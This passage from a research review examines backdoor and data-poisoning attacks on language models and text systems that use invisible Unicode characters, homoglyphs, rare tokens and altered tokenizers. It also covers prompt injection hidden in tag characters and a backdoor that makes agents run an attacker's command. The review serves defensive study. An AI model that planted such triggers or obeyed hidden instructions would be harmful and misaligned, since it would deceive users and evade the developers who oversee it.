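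It is less clear how long the sequence must be. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues got weak results with isolated invisible characters, so they used groups of four. But their model had to reproduce a particular hidden sequence, which is harder than reacting to one as a trigger. The result therefore doesn't rule out single characters as triggers, but it suggests that defenders should expect clusters as well.

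### Under-trained tokens

A hidden character might also matter because its tokens were rare or absent in the model's training data. Developers often build a tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model, so some vocabulary entries rarely or never occur in training. These under-trained tokens, also known as glitch tokens, can produce garbled or unrelated output, and could in principle make convenient triggers. In many models, a token's input embedding (the numbers that represent it) changes only when the token occurs in training, apart from a general shrinking that some developers apply to all weights. If a token first occurs in poisoned examples, nearly everything the model learns about it comes from the attacker.

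Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such tokens automatically by looking for embeddings that had stayed close to their starting values or shrunk towards zero. They then asked the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%. Typically between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary failed this test.

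Land and Bartolo found that every ASCII control character in GPT-2 except the line feed appeared untrained, even the tab. In Mistral's models, one of the most under-trained tokens was a single private-use character, U+EFC0. The vocabulary of Cohere's Command R models contained several tokens made from the English flag emoji and the tag characters that follow it. Land and Bartolo traced these to an open-source program for parsing Wikipedia, since fixed, which converted pictures of flags into emoji. Tag characters were evidently common enough in the tokenizer's source text to enter the vocabulary without any attacker's involvement.

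But Land and Bartolo don't test whether the model can handle tokens that hold only part of a character, because their test prompts need text that can be displayed. They list these tokens separately. Most hidden characters in the ten-tokenizer study split into tokens of this kind.

Later work has concentrated on glitch tokens in general. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024) classifies 7,895 of them and presents a detector. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked each of ten models to repeat every entry in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one task on 11.86% of its vocabulary. This figure is much higher than Land and Bartolo's, partly because spelling and counting are harder tests. With repetition alone it would be about 6.8%. The counts are by model and task, so they don't show how well models handle hidden characters.

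*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct answer. It estimates how much training the single-byte tokens receive by tokenizing 540 MB of public text in 33 languages and scaling the counts up to the size of a pretraining corpus. It then checks the estimates against the embeddings of four open models. If Qwen3.8's corpus had 36 trillion tokens, the figure published for the earlier Qwen3, the typical non-ASCII byte would have occurred about 700 million times. The estimate from Qwen3.8-27B's embeddings was within a factor of four of this.

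A large model has therefore usually learned something about the pieces of a split hidden character, even when it has not learned the character itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that these bytes occur mostly as fragments of rare characters. A trigger made of them would be an unusual combination of well-trained tokens. Tokens for control characters are also better trained than they were in GPT-2. Eight control characters, including the bell, never occurred in the sample, yet their embeddings looked trained in three of the four models. In the sample of program code, 39% of the characters that split into bytes were control characters between U+0080 and U+009F, which typically appear when software misreads an older Windows encoding.

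Tag characters all begin with the byte F3, which did not occur in the sample, but its embedding in Qwen3.8-27B looks trained. The embeddings of F3 and two neighbouring bytes, F1 and F2, had lengths between 0.70 and 0.95, compared with about 0.23 for vocabulary rows that the model can never use. Corrupted or binary data probably accounts for F1 and F2, which begin only code points to which Unicode has assigned no character. It could account for F3 as well, so the F3 embedding does not establish that Qwen's training data contained tag characters.

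## Poisoning experiments on text classifiers and translation systems

A tokenizer that passes a hidden character to the model makes a backdoor possible, but only a training experiment can show whether the model learns it. Two research groups ran such experiments in 2020 and 2021. They used BERT, translation models, and LSTMs (an older design that reads text one word at a time), all small by present standards.

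### Hidden characters in reviews

The first version of *BadNL*, from 2020, used no hidden characters. The researchers copied training reviews, added a trigger to each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted, and trained the model on the originals and copies together. One kind of trigger changed a word by one letter, such as "fool" to "food". The new word had to be in the model's dictionary, because the model treated every misspelling as the same unknown word. These visible triggers succeeded on about 91% to 92% of test reviews. On IMDB film reviews, they also lowered the model's accuracy on clean text by 6.1%.

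The October 2021 revision of the study added triggers made by inserting characters from a set of 24 zero-width and 31 ASCII control characters into words. The researchers used LSTMs for IMDB and Amazon reviews, and BERT for SST-5, a set of single-sentence film reviews with five possible ratings. With the trigger at the end of the text, the attack success rates were 99.9% on IMDB, 99.3% on Amazon and 100% on SST-5. *Fall of Giants* had already suggested that year that a rare sequence of zero-width characters could serve as a trigger, but had not tested the idea.

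These figures come from experiments in which the researchers added one poisoned copy of every review, so half of the training data was poisoned, which few outside attackers could achieve. More usefully, the attack still succeeded 98.9% of the time on SST-5 when the poisoned copies amounted to only 3% of the original dataset. *BadNL* reports that triggers worked at the beginning, middle and end of a text, and that the poisoned models remained about as accurate on clean reviews as unpoisoned ones.

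The success rates may slightly overstate the attack's effect. They are the share of triggered reviews that received the attacker's label, and the published examples include reviews that already had that label. A clean model would therefore score above zero, possibly well above zero on a dataset with only two labels.

The researchers also paid ten people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare 700 pairs of original and poisoned texts. The workers gave 2 points if the meaning was the same, 1 if it had changed acceptably and 0 if it had changed significantly. Hidden characters scored highest of the seven kinds of trigger, 81.8% above visible misspellings. This is unsurprising, because the characters do not show on a web page and the workers saw two reviews that looked identical. The test measured whether the meaning survived, so it gives little evidence of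 whether someone checking the raw data would find the characters.

The researchers also poisoned between 0.1% and 1% of 4.6 million English-German sentence pairs and used them to fine-tune a translation model. The trigger was supposed to make the model add "Ich liebe Deutsch" ("I love German") to an otherwise normal translation, and an attempt counted as a success only if the whole sentence appeared. When the researchers poisoned more than 0.6% of the pairs (about 27,000), hidden characters triggered the sentence over 90% of the time. The model's BLEU score, which measures similarity to human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, fell by less than 0.2.

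### Look-alike letters in three tasks

*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) used homoglyphs instead, which BERT's cleaning step leaves unchanged. The researchers replaced letters at a chosen position with look-alikes from a list that the Unicode Consortium publishes for security purposes. The paper also assumes a weaker attacker than *BadNL*, which lets the attacker train the model. The attacker here only plants text on websites that a developer later crawls, controls less than 3% of the training data, and does not need to know the model's structure.

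The same paper tests a second attack that involves no unusual characters. A language model writes a fluent sentence, and the target model learns to react to the style of machine-written text. The abstract gives one success rate for each of the three tasks and attributes them to the "two hidden backdoor attacks" together. Two of these rates match the results for the generated sentences, so citing them as evidence about homoglyphs would be a mistake.

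| Task | Homoglyph trigger: poisoning rate and success | Generated-sentence trigger: poisoning rate and success | Figure in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment detection | 0.3%: 97.91% | 1%: 99.40% (simple generator); 3%: 97% (GPT-2-based generator) | 97%, from generated sentences |
| English-French translation | 0.05%: close to 100% | 0.2%: above 92% (simple); 0.5%: over 95% (GPT-2-based) | 95.1%, from generated sentences |
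| Question answering | 0.03%: 91.12% | 0.05%: 88.73% to 90.95% (simple); 0.5%: 91.13% to 92.16% (GPT-2-based) | 91.12%, from homoglyphs |

Homoglyphs generally needed less poisoned data than generated sentences because they produce much the same signal in every example. Generated sentences vary, so the model has to learn their style.

For toxic comment detection, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on a balanced set of 32,450 comments, keeping a tenth for validation. They altered some of the toxic comments and relabelled them as harmless. Poisoning 87 comments was enough for a success rate of 97.91%. AUC, which measures how well a classifier separates two groups (50% is chance), was 94.80% for the clean model and 95.25% for the poisoned one, so a developer who checked only this score would not have noticed the attack.

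The number of replaced letters had a larger effect than their position. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the success rates were:

| Letters replaced | Beginning of comment | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.70% | 68.64% | 85.59% |
| 2 | 94.95% | 94.40% | 92.36% |
| 3 | 98.65% | 96.43% | 94.03% |
| 4 | 99.45% | 97.72% | 95.26% |
| 5 | 99.45% | 96.92% | 95.81% |

In the translation experiment, the trigger made the model add a French sentence before the correct translation, with the meaning that more information about the election was available "on our website". The training set had 40.8 million sentence pairs, so even the lowest poisoning rate, 0.05%, meant about 20,000 poisoned pairs. One pass through the data was enough to implant the backdoor, and the BLEU score rose slightly.

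Position mattered much more here. The researchers trained the model with altered letters at the start of the sentence, then tried them elsewhere. With the largest trigger they tested, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time at the start, 35.6% at a random position and 5.7% at the end. The model had apparently learned to respond to an odd beginning rather than to odd characters in general. A tester who put the right trigger in the wrong place could easily conclude that the model was clean. Position may matter less in newer models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that it made little difference in backdoored versions of two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though the triggers in that study were words rather than altered letters.

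The question-answering experiment had the lowest poisoning rate, with 27 altered examples in a training set of 92,024. The model answers by selecting a passage from a text it is given, so it can give the attacker's answer only if the text contains it. The researchers inserted a fixed sentence, "An apple a day keeps the doctor away", into the text and trained the model to select it whenever the question contained homoglyphs. A real attacker would have to control part of the text and get users to paste in a question containing homoglyphs. On ordinary questions, the backdoored models gave exactly the right answer between 79.87% and 80.92% of the time, at least as often as the clean model.

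### How an unknown token becomes a signal

Both studies rely on the unknown token. If "delivery" contains a look-alike letter outside the tokenizer's vocabulary, the comment "The delivery was late" reaches the model as "the [UNK] was late".

Every poisoned example contains [UNK] and has the attacker's label, while clean examples seldom contain [UNK] and have varying labels when they do. The token therefore predicts the attacker's label very well, often better than the words around it, and the model learns to rely on it. The attacker can use different look-alikes each time, because every unrecognised letter becomes the same token.

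*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* supports this explanation by showing the [UNK] tokens in BERT's tokenizer output. It also plots the model's internal representations of comments, and triggered toxic comments lie close to harmless ones. A more direct test would be to check whether an unrelated word that a poisoned model doesn't recognise also activates its backdoor.

This explanation seems incomplete, because the attack's success rose with each letter replaced in a word, up to about four. If a single replacement always turned the word into [UNK], further replacements would not help the attacker. BERT's vocabulary probably includes some letters from other alphabets, so a word with one Cyrillic letter may break into unusual pieces instead of becoming [UNK]. Each further replacement would make [UNK] more likely.

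The translation model also seems to have received more than an unknown token. In one published example, the trigger replaced the first three letters of "Unfortunately", and the model still translated the word correctly as "Malheureusement". Translation systems of this type split words into parts, so the unknown tokens probably stood only for the replaced letters, and the model could translate the word from the rest. The choice of look-alikes affects how easily a trigger can be detected or removed. The three in this example were a bold italic "U", a Gothic "n" and a typewriter-style "f", all mathematical symbols. A careful reader might notice them, and NFKC normalisation would turn them back into ordinary letters.

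Unknown tokens also cause errors in models that nobody has poisoned, and neither study subtracts these errors from its success rates. *Fall of Giants* measured such errors in several small classifiers trained on clean tweets, by putting one zero-width space into each negative word of about 75,000 negative tweets. In a word-level model with an unknown token, the share of these tweets classified as positive rose from 6.25% to 37.29%. A character-level model that discarded unknown characters showed no increase. This effect could explain part of the success on toxic comments, particularly where the altered word was the insulting one, but it could hardly account for 97.91%. The translation results are stronger evidence that the models learned a backdoor, because a clean model has practically no chance of adding the attacker's sentence by accident.

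### The 100% result on BERT

BERT's standard cleaning step should delete most or all of the hidden characters used in *BadNL*, leaving the model no trigger to learn. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's most striking figure.

The hidden characters, or some trace of them, must have reached the model. If the tokenizer had deleted them, BERT would have received each review twice at the heaviest poisoning rate, once with its true rating and once with the attacker's. It might then have learned to give the attacker's rating to nearly everything, which would count as a 100% successful attack even though the model never saw the trigger. But its accuracy on clean reviews would have collapsed, and the researchers report no such collapse. The result at 3% is stronger evidence, because so few mislabelled copies could not have changed the ratings of almost all the test reviews unless something distinguished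 them from the clean reviews.

*BadNL* does not explain how, though it acknowledges that a related model, which its researchers used to compare the meanings of sentences, may discard the characters. The researchers may have used a tokenizer with cleaning switched off. Alternatively, their own preparation of the text, which converted it to lower case, split it into words and removed common words and punctuation, may have replaced the altered words before BERT's tokenizer could repair them. Some of the characters may also fall outside the groups that the cleaning step deletes. At least one blank-looking character, the blank braille pattern, does. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), a study of backdoors that a compiler adds to a model, shows BERT's tokenizer turning it into [UNK].

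The result therefore shows that BERT can learn a hidden-character trigger when the characters reach it, but it is weak evidence that developers who use the standard tokenizer are exposed to zero-width triggers. The LSTM results on IMDB and Amazon are easier to accept, since a simple dictionary lookup has no cleaning step like the tokenizer's unless a developer adds one. The cleaning step also gives no reason to doubt the homoglyph results on BERT.

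### Later experiments with the same triggers

Several later studies reused these triggers, mostly in systems that combine text with images. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) put homoglyph backdoors into the text encoder of an image generator, the part that interprets the user's description. A single look-alike letter in the description, such as a Cyrillic "o", could make the generator ignore the description and follow one the attacker had chosen, or add a particular style or object to the picture.

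*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) introduced an attack called BadT2I. *BlackMirror* (2026) repeated the attack to test a detector, using a zero-width space at the start of the prompt as the trigger. The backdoored generator replaced one object with another, for example drawing a bicycle when the prompt asked for a motorbike. The clean generator drew the right object from the same prompt, so the hidden character alone did not cause the error. *BlackMirror* also calls the letter "ô", the trigger of another attack, an "invisible character" although it is visible, so claims about invisible triggers are worth checking against the actual code point.

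The closest test to a modern repetition of *BadNL* is *Follow My Eyes*, in which Romero, Ali and colleagues (2026) poisoned a model that predicts where a person will look while searching a picture for a named object. Their text trigger was a single zero-width space in a request such as "find the fork". They poisoned between 2.5% and 10% of 21,622 training examples. In one attack the model then predicted a search for a knife instead, and in another it predicted a longer search for the right object. They report that the attacks worked with text, image and combined triggers, with success rates of up to 61% for the wrong object and 93.5% for the longer search. These rates are the best across all three trigger types, so neither can be attributed to the zero-width space alone.

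This model processes its requests with RoBERTa, whose byte-level tokenizer produces no unknown tokens. If the text trigger worked as reported, the model learned to react to the character's own token or tokens, and newer language models with similar tokenizers can probably do the same. A trigger learned through one tokenizer may work less well with another. In *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), which used a different kind of poisoned text, examples built for RoBERTa's tokenizer succeeded 93.5% of the time on RoBERTa and only 5.5% on BERT.

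## Experiments on large language models

No published study appears to have used a hidden character as the trigger for a backdoor in a large language model, either in pretraining or in instruction fine-tuning. Separate experiments have shown that models with billions of weights can memorise hidden characters during fine-tuning, and that a few hundred documents with a visible trigger can be enough to plant a backdoor in pretraining. In tests, some finished models could read text spelled out in tag characters.

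### Memorising hidden marks

Li and colleagues sent invisible characters through websites, cleaning pipelines and tokenizers. They also tested whether fine-tuned models reproduce hidden marks that an author has put into documents. To check a model for the marks, the author only needs to be able to send it prompts.

Each mark consists of eight clusters of four invisible characters. The first five clusters form a cue and the other three form a reply. Li and colleagues put most of the cue in one part of a text and the reply in the next, repeating the clusters every few words. A typical blog post contained the mark about 12 times, and a typical news article about 47 times.

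The author tests a model by giving it a marked passage that stops just before the reply. The test succeeds if the model's continuation contains all 12 characters of the reply in the right order. The author also runs the test with 99 random, unpublished marks. A model that never saw the published mark has at most a 1% chance of scoring higher on it than on all 99 unpublished marks. In more than 100,000 prompts with unpublished marks, the models never produced the matching reply.

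Li and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on sets of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. With only a few marked documents, the models almost never reproduced the reply. Above a certain number, the rate rose sharply, then levelled off at between 75% and 98% of prompts. On the blog posts, the rise came at about 40 marked documents for Llama and 60 for Mistral, and both models reached about 75% with 70 marked documents.

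| Texts | Model | Reply reproduced, 40 marked documents | Reply reproduced, 50 marked documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | Llama-2-7B | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Blog posts | Mistral-7B | 28.0% | 43.1% |
| Poems | Llama-2-7B | 75.3% | 81.5% |
| Poems | Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| News articles | Llama-2-7B | 81.5% | 89.8% |
| News articles | Mistral-7B | 29.8% | 77.2% |

The number of repetitions in each document does not explain these differences. News articles contained the mark more than four times as often as poems, yet Mistral reproduced it far more reliably from 40 poems than from 40 articles.

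Lowering the share of marked documents did not consistently reduce how often models reproduced the marks. Li and colleagues kept the number of marked documents fixed and added unmarked ones, lowering the marked share from 6% to 0.25%. Mistral, for example, reproduced the news mark in 74% of prompts after training on 3,000 documents, but in only about 25% after training on 1,000 or 9,000. Li and colleagues suspect that chance has a large effect in such small training sets. A developer who finds hidden characters in 0.25% of a fine-tuning set therefore cannot assume that the model will be unaffected by them.

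In another experiment, the training set had 5,000 documents and up to 50 marks, each in its own group of documents. The marks did not interfere with one another. Mistral's rate rose from between 50% and 70% with one mark to above 85% with 50, possibly because the model learned the general pattern of hidden clusters following other hidden clusters, which made each mark easier to learn.

Li and colleagues repeated this experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, using 100 documents per mark to allow for its size. Its rates were lower with few marks, but they rose steadily and became high on all three kinds of text. They also varied less from mark to mark than in the smaller models. With fifty marks, there were 5,000 marked documents. If the training set was the same size as for the smaller models, all of its documents were marked at that point, so the highest rates are weak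 evidence of what an attacker who controls a small part of the data could achieve.

### How often an audit would miss a mark

When 40 blog posts were marked, Mistral reproduced the reply in 28% of prompts. An author who sends one prompt for each of the 40 posts therefore has a 0.72^40 chance of never seeing the reply, or about two in a million. With 30 marked posts the rate was 6%, so the chance of a complete miss is 0.94^30, or about 16%. The study's table also gives this figure, although its text puts the chance below 1% for every model and dataset at 30 documents. Sending each prompt three times would reduce the 16% to about 0.4%.

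All of these figures assume that each prompt is an independent attempt, but the results for individual marks show otherwise. Li and colleagues tested five marks on each combination of model and text. In the news articles, Mistral reproduced four of the marks but never the fifth. An author who received that mark would have found nothing, however many prompts they sent. The test detected 29 of the 30 combinations of mark, model and text, so a miss rate of about one in 30 is a more realistic estimate for a collection of this size than two in a million.

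The cue and reply resemble the trigger and response of a backdoor, but the reply consisted of more hidden characters, so the experiment does not show that hidden characters can change a model's visible answers. A backdoor trigger also has to work in text that the model has never seen, and these prompts came from the marked documents themselves. The model had seen the same visible words before the reply in training, and those words may have helped to produce it. The tests with unpublished marks don't settle whether they did, because each test checked for a different reply.

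Li and colleagues do not claim that their method works in pretraining. They expect that pretraining, and some kinds of fine-tuning that adjust all the weights, may weaken the signal.

### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

Pretraining experiments have tested real backdoors, but with visible triggers. The early ones measured the poison as a share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion weights. Three of their four attacks measurably survived post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The simplest attack, which made the model produce gibberish, survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. If success depends on this share, large models are hard to attack, since 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus is a billion tokens.

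Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents an attack needs grows with the size of the training data. The researchers, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The trigger, `<SUDO>`, was visible to anyone reading the document.

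The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when a text's tokens are less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size ended up producing gibberish after the trigger, where perplexity rose by more than 200, and normal text without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

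Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when three made-up Latin words followed them, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In a second experiment, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer in German after the trigger more than 80% of the time. This took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to a formula the researchers fitted to these results, a hundredfold increase in the data requires only about five more poisoned examples, though they caution that other formulas could fit equally well.

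The number of poisoned examples required depends, however, on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. With 1,000 training examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned ones at a low learning rate but only 20 at a rate 16 times higher. Continued training on clean data also weakened the backdoors, and in some of the Llama experiments removed them almost completely. In its account of the research, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

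The length of the poisoned documents may matter too. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. Graf and colleagues traced much shorter comments into a pretraining corpus, and counted each as one poisoned document when estimating how many pages an attacker would have to try. If the number of poisoned tokens also matters, an attacker would need many more comments.

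### Whether backdoors survive post-training

A backdoor planted in pretraining threatens users only if it survives post-training. Souly and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models with a backdoor that made them switch to German. The training examples paired questions in German with answers in English. About 100 examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. On Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose pretraining they had continued with poisoned data, similar training reduced it almost to zero. But these examples opposed the behaviour that the backdoor had taught, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does may not train against it.

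Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a more dangerous backdoor could survive post-training. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used three stages of clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor still made the agents run a command chosen by the attacker.

One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The other was a row of ten half-width full stops, which are rare but visible marks from East Asian text. The researchers placed this row in a short passage attached to an unrelated task. A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

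| Weights in the model | Success with file-path trigger | Success with rare punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The rates look high because they count the best of 32 attempts per prompt. If every prompt were equally susceptible, 10.5% would correspond to about 0.35% per attempt. Still, an agent that works for many users makes many attempts, and clean models never issued the command. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

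Hu and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates on the 4-billion-weight model with the punctuation trigger, training one model at each rate. The success rate fell from 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, a slight rise they attribute to chance. The lowest rate amounted to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. That is ten times the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed and a similar number of tokens, but the effect was much weaker. Running a specific command is harder to learn than producing gibberish, and this backdoor also had to survive post-training. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple behaviour measured straight after pretraining.

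The file-path result also suggests that attackers may not need hidden characters. A path that people use contains nothing unusual for a filter to find. But the two triggers appeared in different kinds of prompt, so the difference between their success rates does not measure the effect of the characters alone.

### Why the results may not carry over to hidden triggers

A hidden trigger might work as well in pretraining as a visible one. A byte-level tokenizer turns both into tokens, and the tokens don't indicate whether a character shows on screen. The row of full stops is probably the closest published comparison, since it too is a sequence of Unicode characters that rarely appears in ordinary text.

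There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect. Text extraction may delete the characters before training begins, whereas a visible word in angle brackets is more likely to survive. Stray zero-width spaces are also fairly common on the web, so the training data would contain many followed by normal text, and these examples would weaken the backdoor. A longer hidden sequence would be rarer in clean text but easier to detect with a program that counts unusual characters.

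Hiding the trigger would not hide the rest of a poisoned document. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, half a page or more of random tokens followed the trigger, and a reviewer or quality filter could notice those even if the trigger were hidden.

A direct test would be to pretrain matched models on poisoned documents that differ only in whether the trigger is visible, after running the documents through a real cleaning pipeline. Models with 600 million parameters, the smallest that Souly and colleagues used, would be enough for a first answer.

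### Whether finished models can read tag characters

The behaviour of trained models gives some indirect evidence of what they learn about hidden characters in training. In January 2024 the prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT would follow instructions hidden in pasted text as tag characters, which made it create an image that the visible text didn't ask for. *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who concluded that the training data must have contained such characters. It also quotes an October 2024 press report in which another researcher describes GPT-4 and Claude Opus as able to understand them.

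Rehberger's explanation is plausible, but a model may need fewer examples than the explanation suggests. In UTF-8, every tag letter begins with the same three bytes, and the last byte follows alphabetical order. If a model's tokenizer splits these characters into bytes, reading tag text is much like solving a simple substitution cipher. The three flag emoji that use tag characters contain only nine different letters, so a model that can read whole sentences has either seen other tag text or worked out the remaining letters from the pattern.

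In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested this ability more systematically. Each prompt contained a visible trivia question and a hidden instruction to give a different answer. Graves hid the instruction either in tag characters or in a binary code of two zero-width characters, with eight characters per letter. Some prompts included hints, ranging from a note that certain characters contained a hidden instruction to a full explanation of the code. Graves tested every model with and without the ability to run Python. Across 8,308 outputs, Graves counted how often a model gave only the hidden answer.

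| Model | Followed hidden instruction, no Python | Followed hidden instruction, with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

These averages combine both codes and all levels of hint, and the hints had a large effect. With neither hints nor Python, no model followed the hidden instruction more than 1.1% of the time. With Python alone, the rate was between 0% and 11%. With both, the most susceptible combinations of model and code reached between 98% and 100%. The models typically wrote a short program to decode the characters, so the high rates mostly show that they could decode the hidden text once they knew it was there. Graves put the hints in the system prompt, which an attacker who controls only a web page or document can't normally change. The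 near-zero rates without hints are therefore the better guide to how these five models, which are no longer current, would respond to that attack.

The two companies' models also differed in which code they could read. With Python and hints, GPT-5.2 followed the zero-width code about 70% of the time and almost never followed tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed tag characters 100% of the time and the zero-width code between 48% and 68%. Graves suggests that differences in tokenizers or training data are the likely cause, but did not test either.

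The first explanation looks doubtful for at least one OpenAI tokenizer, GPT-4o's, which produced tokens for every character that Li and colleagues tried, probably including the tag characters. A filter that removes tag characters before they reach the model would also explain the result. ChatGPT's web interface may have such a filter, but Graves used the companies' programming interfaces, which may work differently. If OpenAI filters these characters, GPT-5.2's failure to read them is not evidence about its training data.

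Testing the training-data explanation would require searching a model's corpus for tag text, or training two models that differ only in whether their data contained it. The answer matters for poisoning because a model that reads tag characters fluently might also learn from sentences written in them. Someone could then plant claims invisible to human reviewers in a corpus, without using a trigger. No published experiment appears to have tested whether models learn from such text either.

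## Experiments that tamper with text extraction, tokenizers and shared files

Altering the software and files around a language model can change its results without influencing its training. Researchers have tried this with text-recognition software, tokenizers, chat templates, and the instruction files that users of AI agents share. The attacks on text recognition and instruction files used hidden characters. The tokenizer and chat-template attacks used ordinary visible text, so they show only that files that could also carry hidden characters reach users with little checking.

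### Text recognition that adds a hidden character

Of these attacks, only the one in *Invisible Threats* poisoned training data, and it targeted text-recognition software, not a language model. The researchers made 5,000 images of typed lines from Shakespeare in more than 100 fonts and paired each image with its text. In the poisoned images, a small mark covered the letter "a" or stood just to its right, and the paired text had a zero-width joiner after that letter. They trained Calamari, an open text-recognition program, on the pairs. When the attack works, the program outputs a joiner after a marked "a", and the text looks correct on screen.

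The mark was either grey or coloured and lay either on the letter or beside it, which gave four versions. The researchers trained three models for each version at each of five poisoning rates (0%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%), for 60 models in all.

They measure the attack's success by averaging two percentages: the share of marks that produced a joiner, and 100 minus the character error rate. The error rate counts wrong, missing and extra letters as a percentage of the text, with the joiners removed. An unpoisoned model adds no joiners but reads the letters almost perfectly, so it scores about 50%. If a model reads every letter correctly, a score of 90% means that 80% of the marks produced a joiner. The abstract gives about 90% as the share of poisoned images that produced hidden characters. If that figure is the combined score, the share is also 90% only if the character error rate was about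 10%.

Other figures in the study don't fit its design. In their conclusion, the researchers report scores above 80% when 40% of the training images were poisoned, and 90% at rates above 60%, but they didn't list 40% or 60% among the rates they tested. They may have read these values off a graph, between the tested points. In the results section, they also mention "40% of precision" at a poisoning rate of 20%. This can't be the combined score, which starts near 50% and rises with the poisoning rate. It may be the share of marks that worked, in which case the combined score would be about 70%.

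More poisoning made the attack stronger, marks beside the letter worked better than marks on top of it, and italic fonts were more vulnerable than bold ones, though the direction of these effects is clearer than their size. On unmarked images, every model had an error rate below 20%, and the rate rose slightly with poisoning, possibly because a model whose training images all carry the mark never learns to treat an unmarked "a" differently and so may add a joiner there too.

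The researchers did not test how the joiners affect a language model that later reads the text. They rely instead on *Fall of Giants*, in which zero-width characters made Google Translate turn "I wanna kill you" into an Italian phrase meaning "I love you". The effect would depend on the tokenizer, since BERT's standard tokenizer deletes joiners and SentencePiece's default rules turn them into spaces. A cleaning step that removes only the zero-width space would leave these joiners in a dataset built from scanned pages.

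### Altered tokenizers

Training fits a model's weights to one pairing of tokens and numbers, so if someone changes the pairing afterwards, the model may receive the number for a different word. In *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) used this to make models misread chosen words. In one version, the altered tokenizer replaced the chosen word's token with another word's. In the other, it kept the word and added one to three extra tokens next to it. The chosen words were ordinary visible words, such as "good", "food" and the names of politicians.

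The experiments used three models for each of three tasks and covered the three main types of tokenizer that split words into parts. The reported total of nine models counts BERT twice because it was used in two tasks.

| Task | Models | Success when a word was replaced | Success when words were added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | 78.1% to 86.5% | 70.4% to 96.9% |
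| Name recognition | BERT, GPT-2, ALBERT | 100% | 80.3% to 92.4% |
| English-German translation | BERT2BERT, mBART-50, T5 | 100% | 100% |

Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. Replacing a name was bound to defeat name recognition, because the name never reached the model. In sentiment classification, the success rates include any sentences that the untampered model would also have misjudged. The rates for one of the two sentiment datasets are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that Huang and colleagues tested only 32 sentences there. Each sentence would then change the rate by about three percentage points.

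The effect of the tampering was clearest in translation, where the altered tokenizers removed the name "Clinton" or put an insult before "Trump" and left the rest of the sentence mostly intact. Translation quality did not change on sentences without those names. In the other two tasks, the altered tokenizers made the models somewhat worse on ordinary text, which also contains the entries that Huang and colleagues had reassigned. Replacing words lowered the classifiers' scores on clean reviews by 0.74 percentage points on average, and adding words lowered them by about 3 points. A developer who compared the downloaded model with its published results might notice a drop of 3 points, but probably not one of 0.74.

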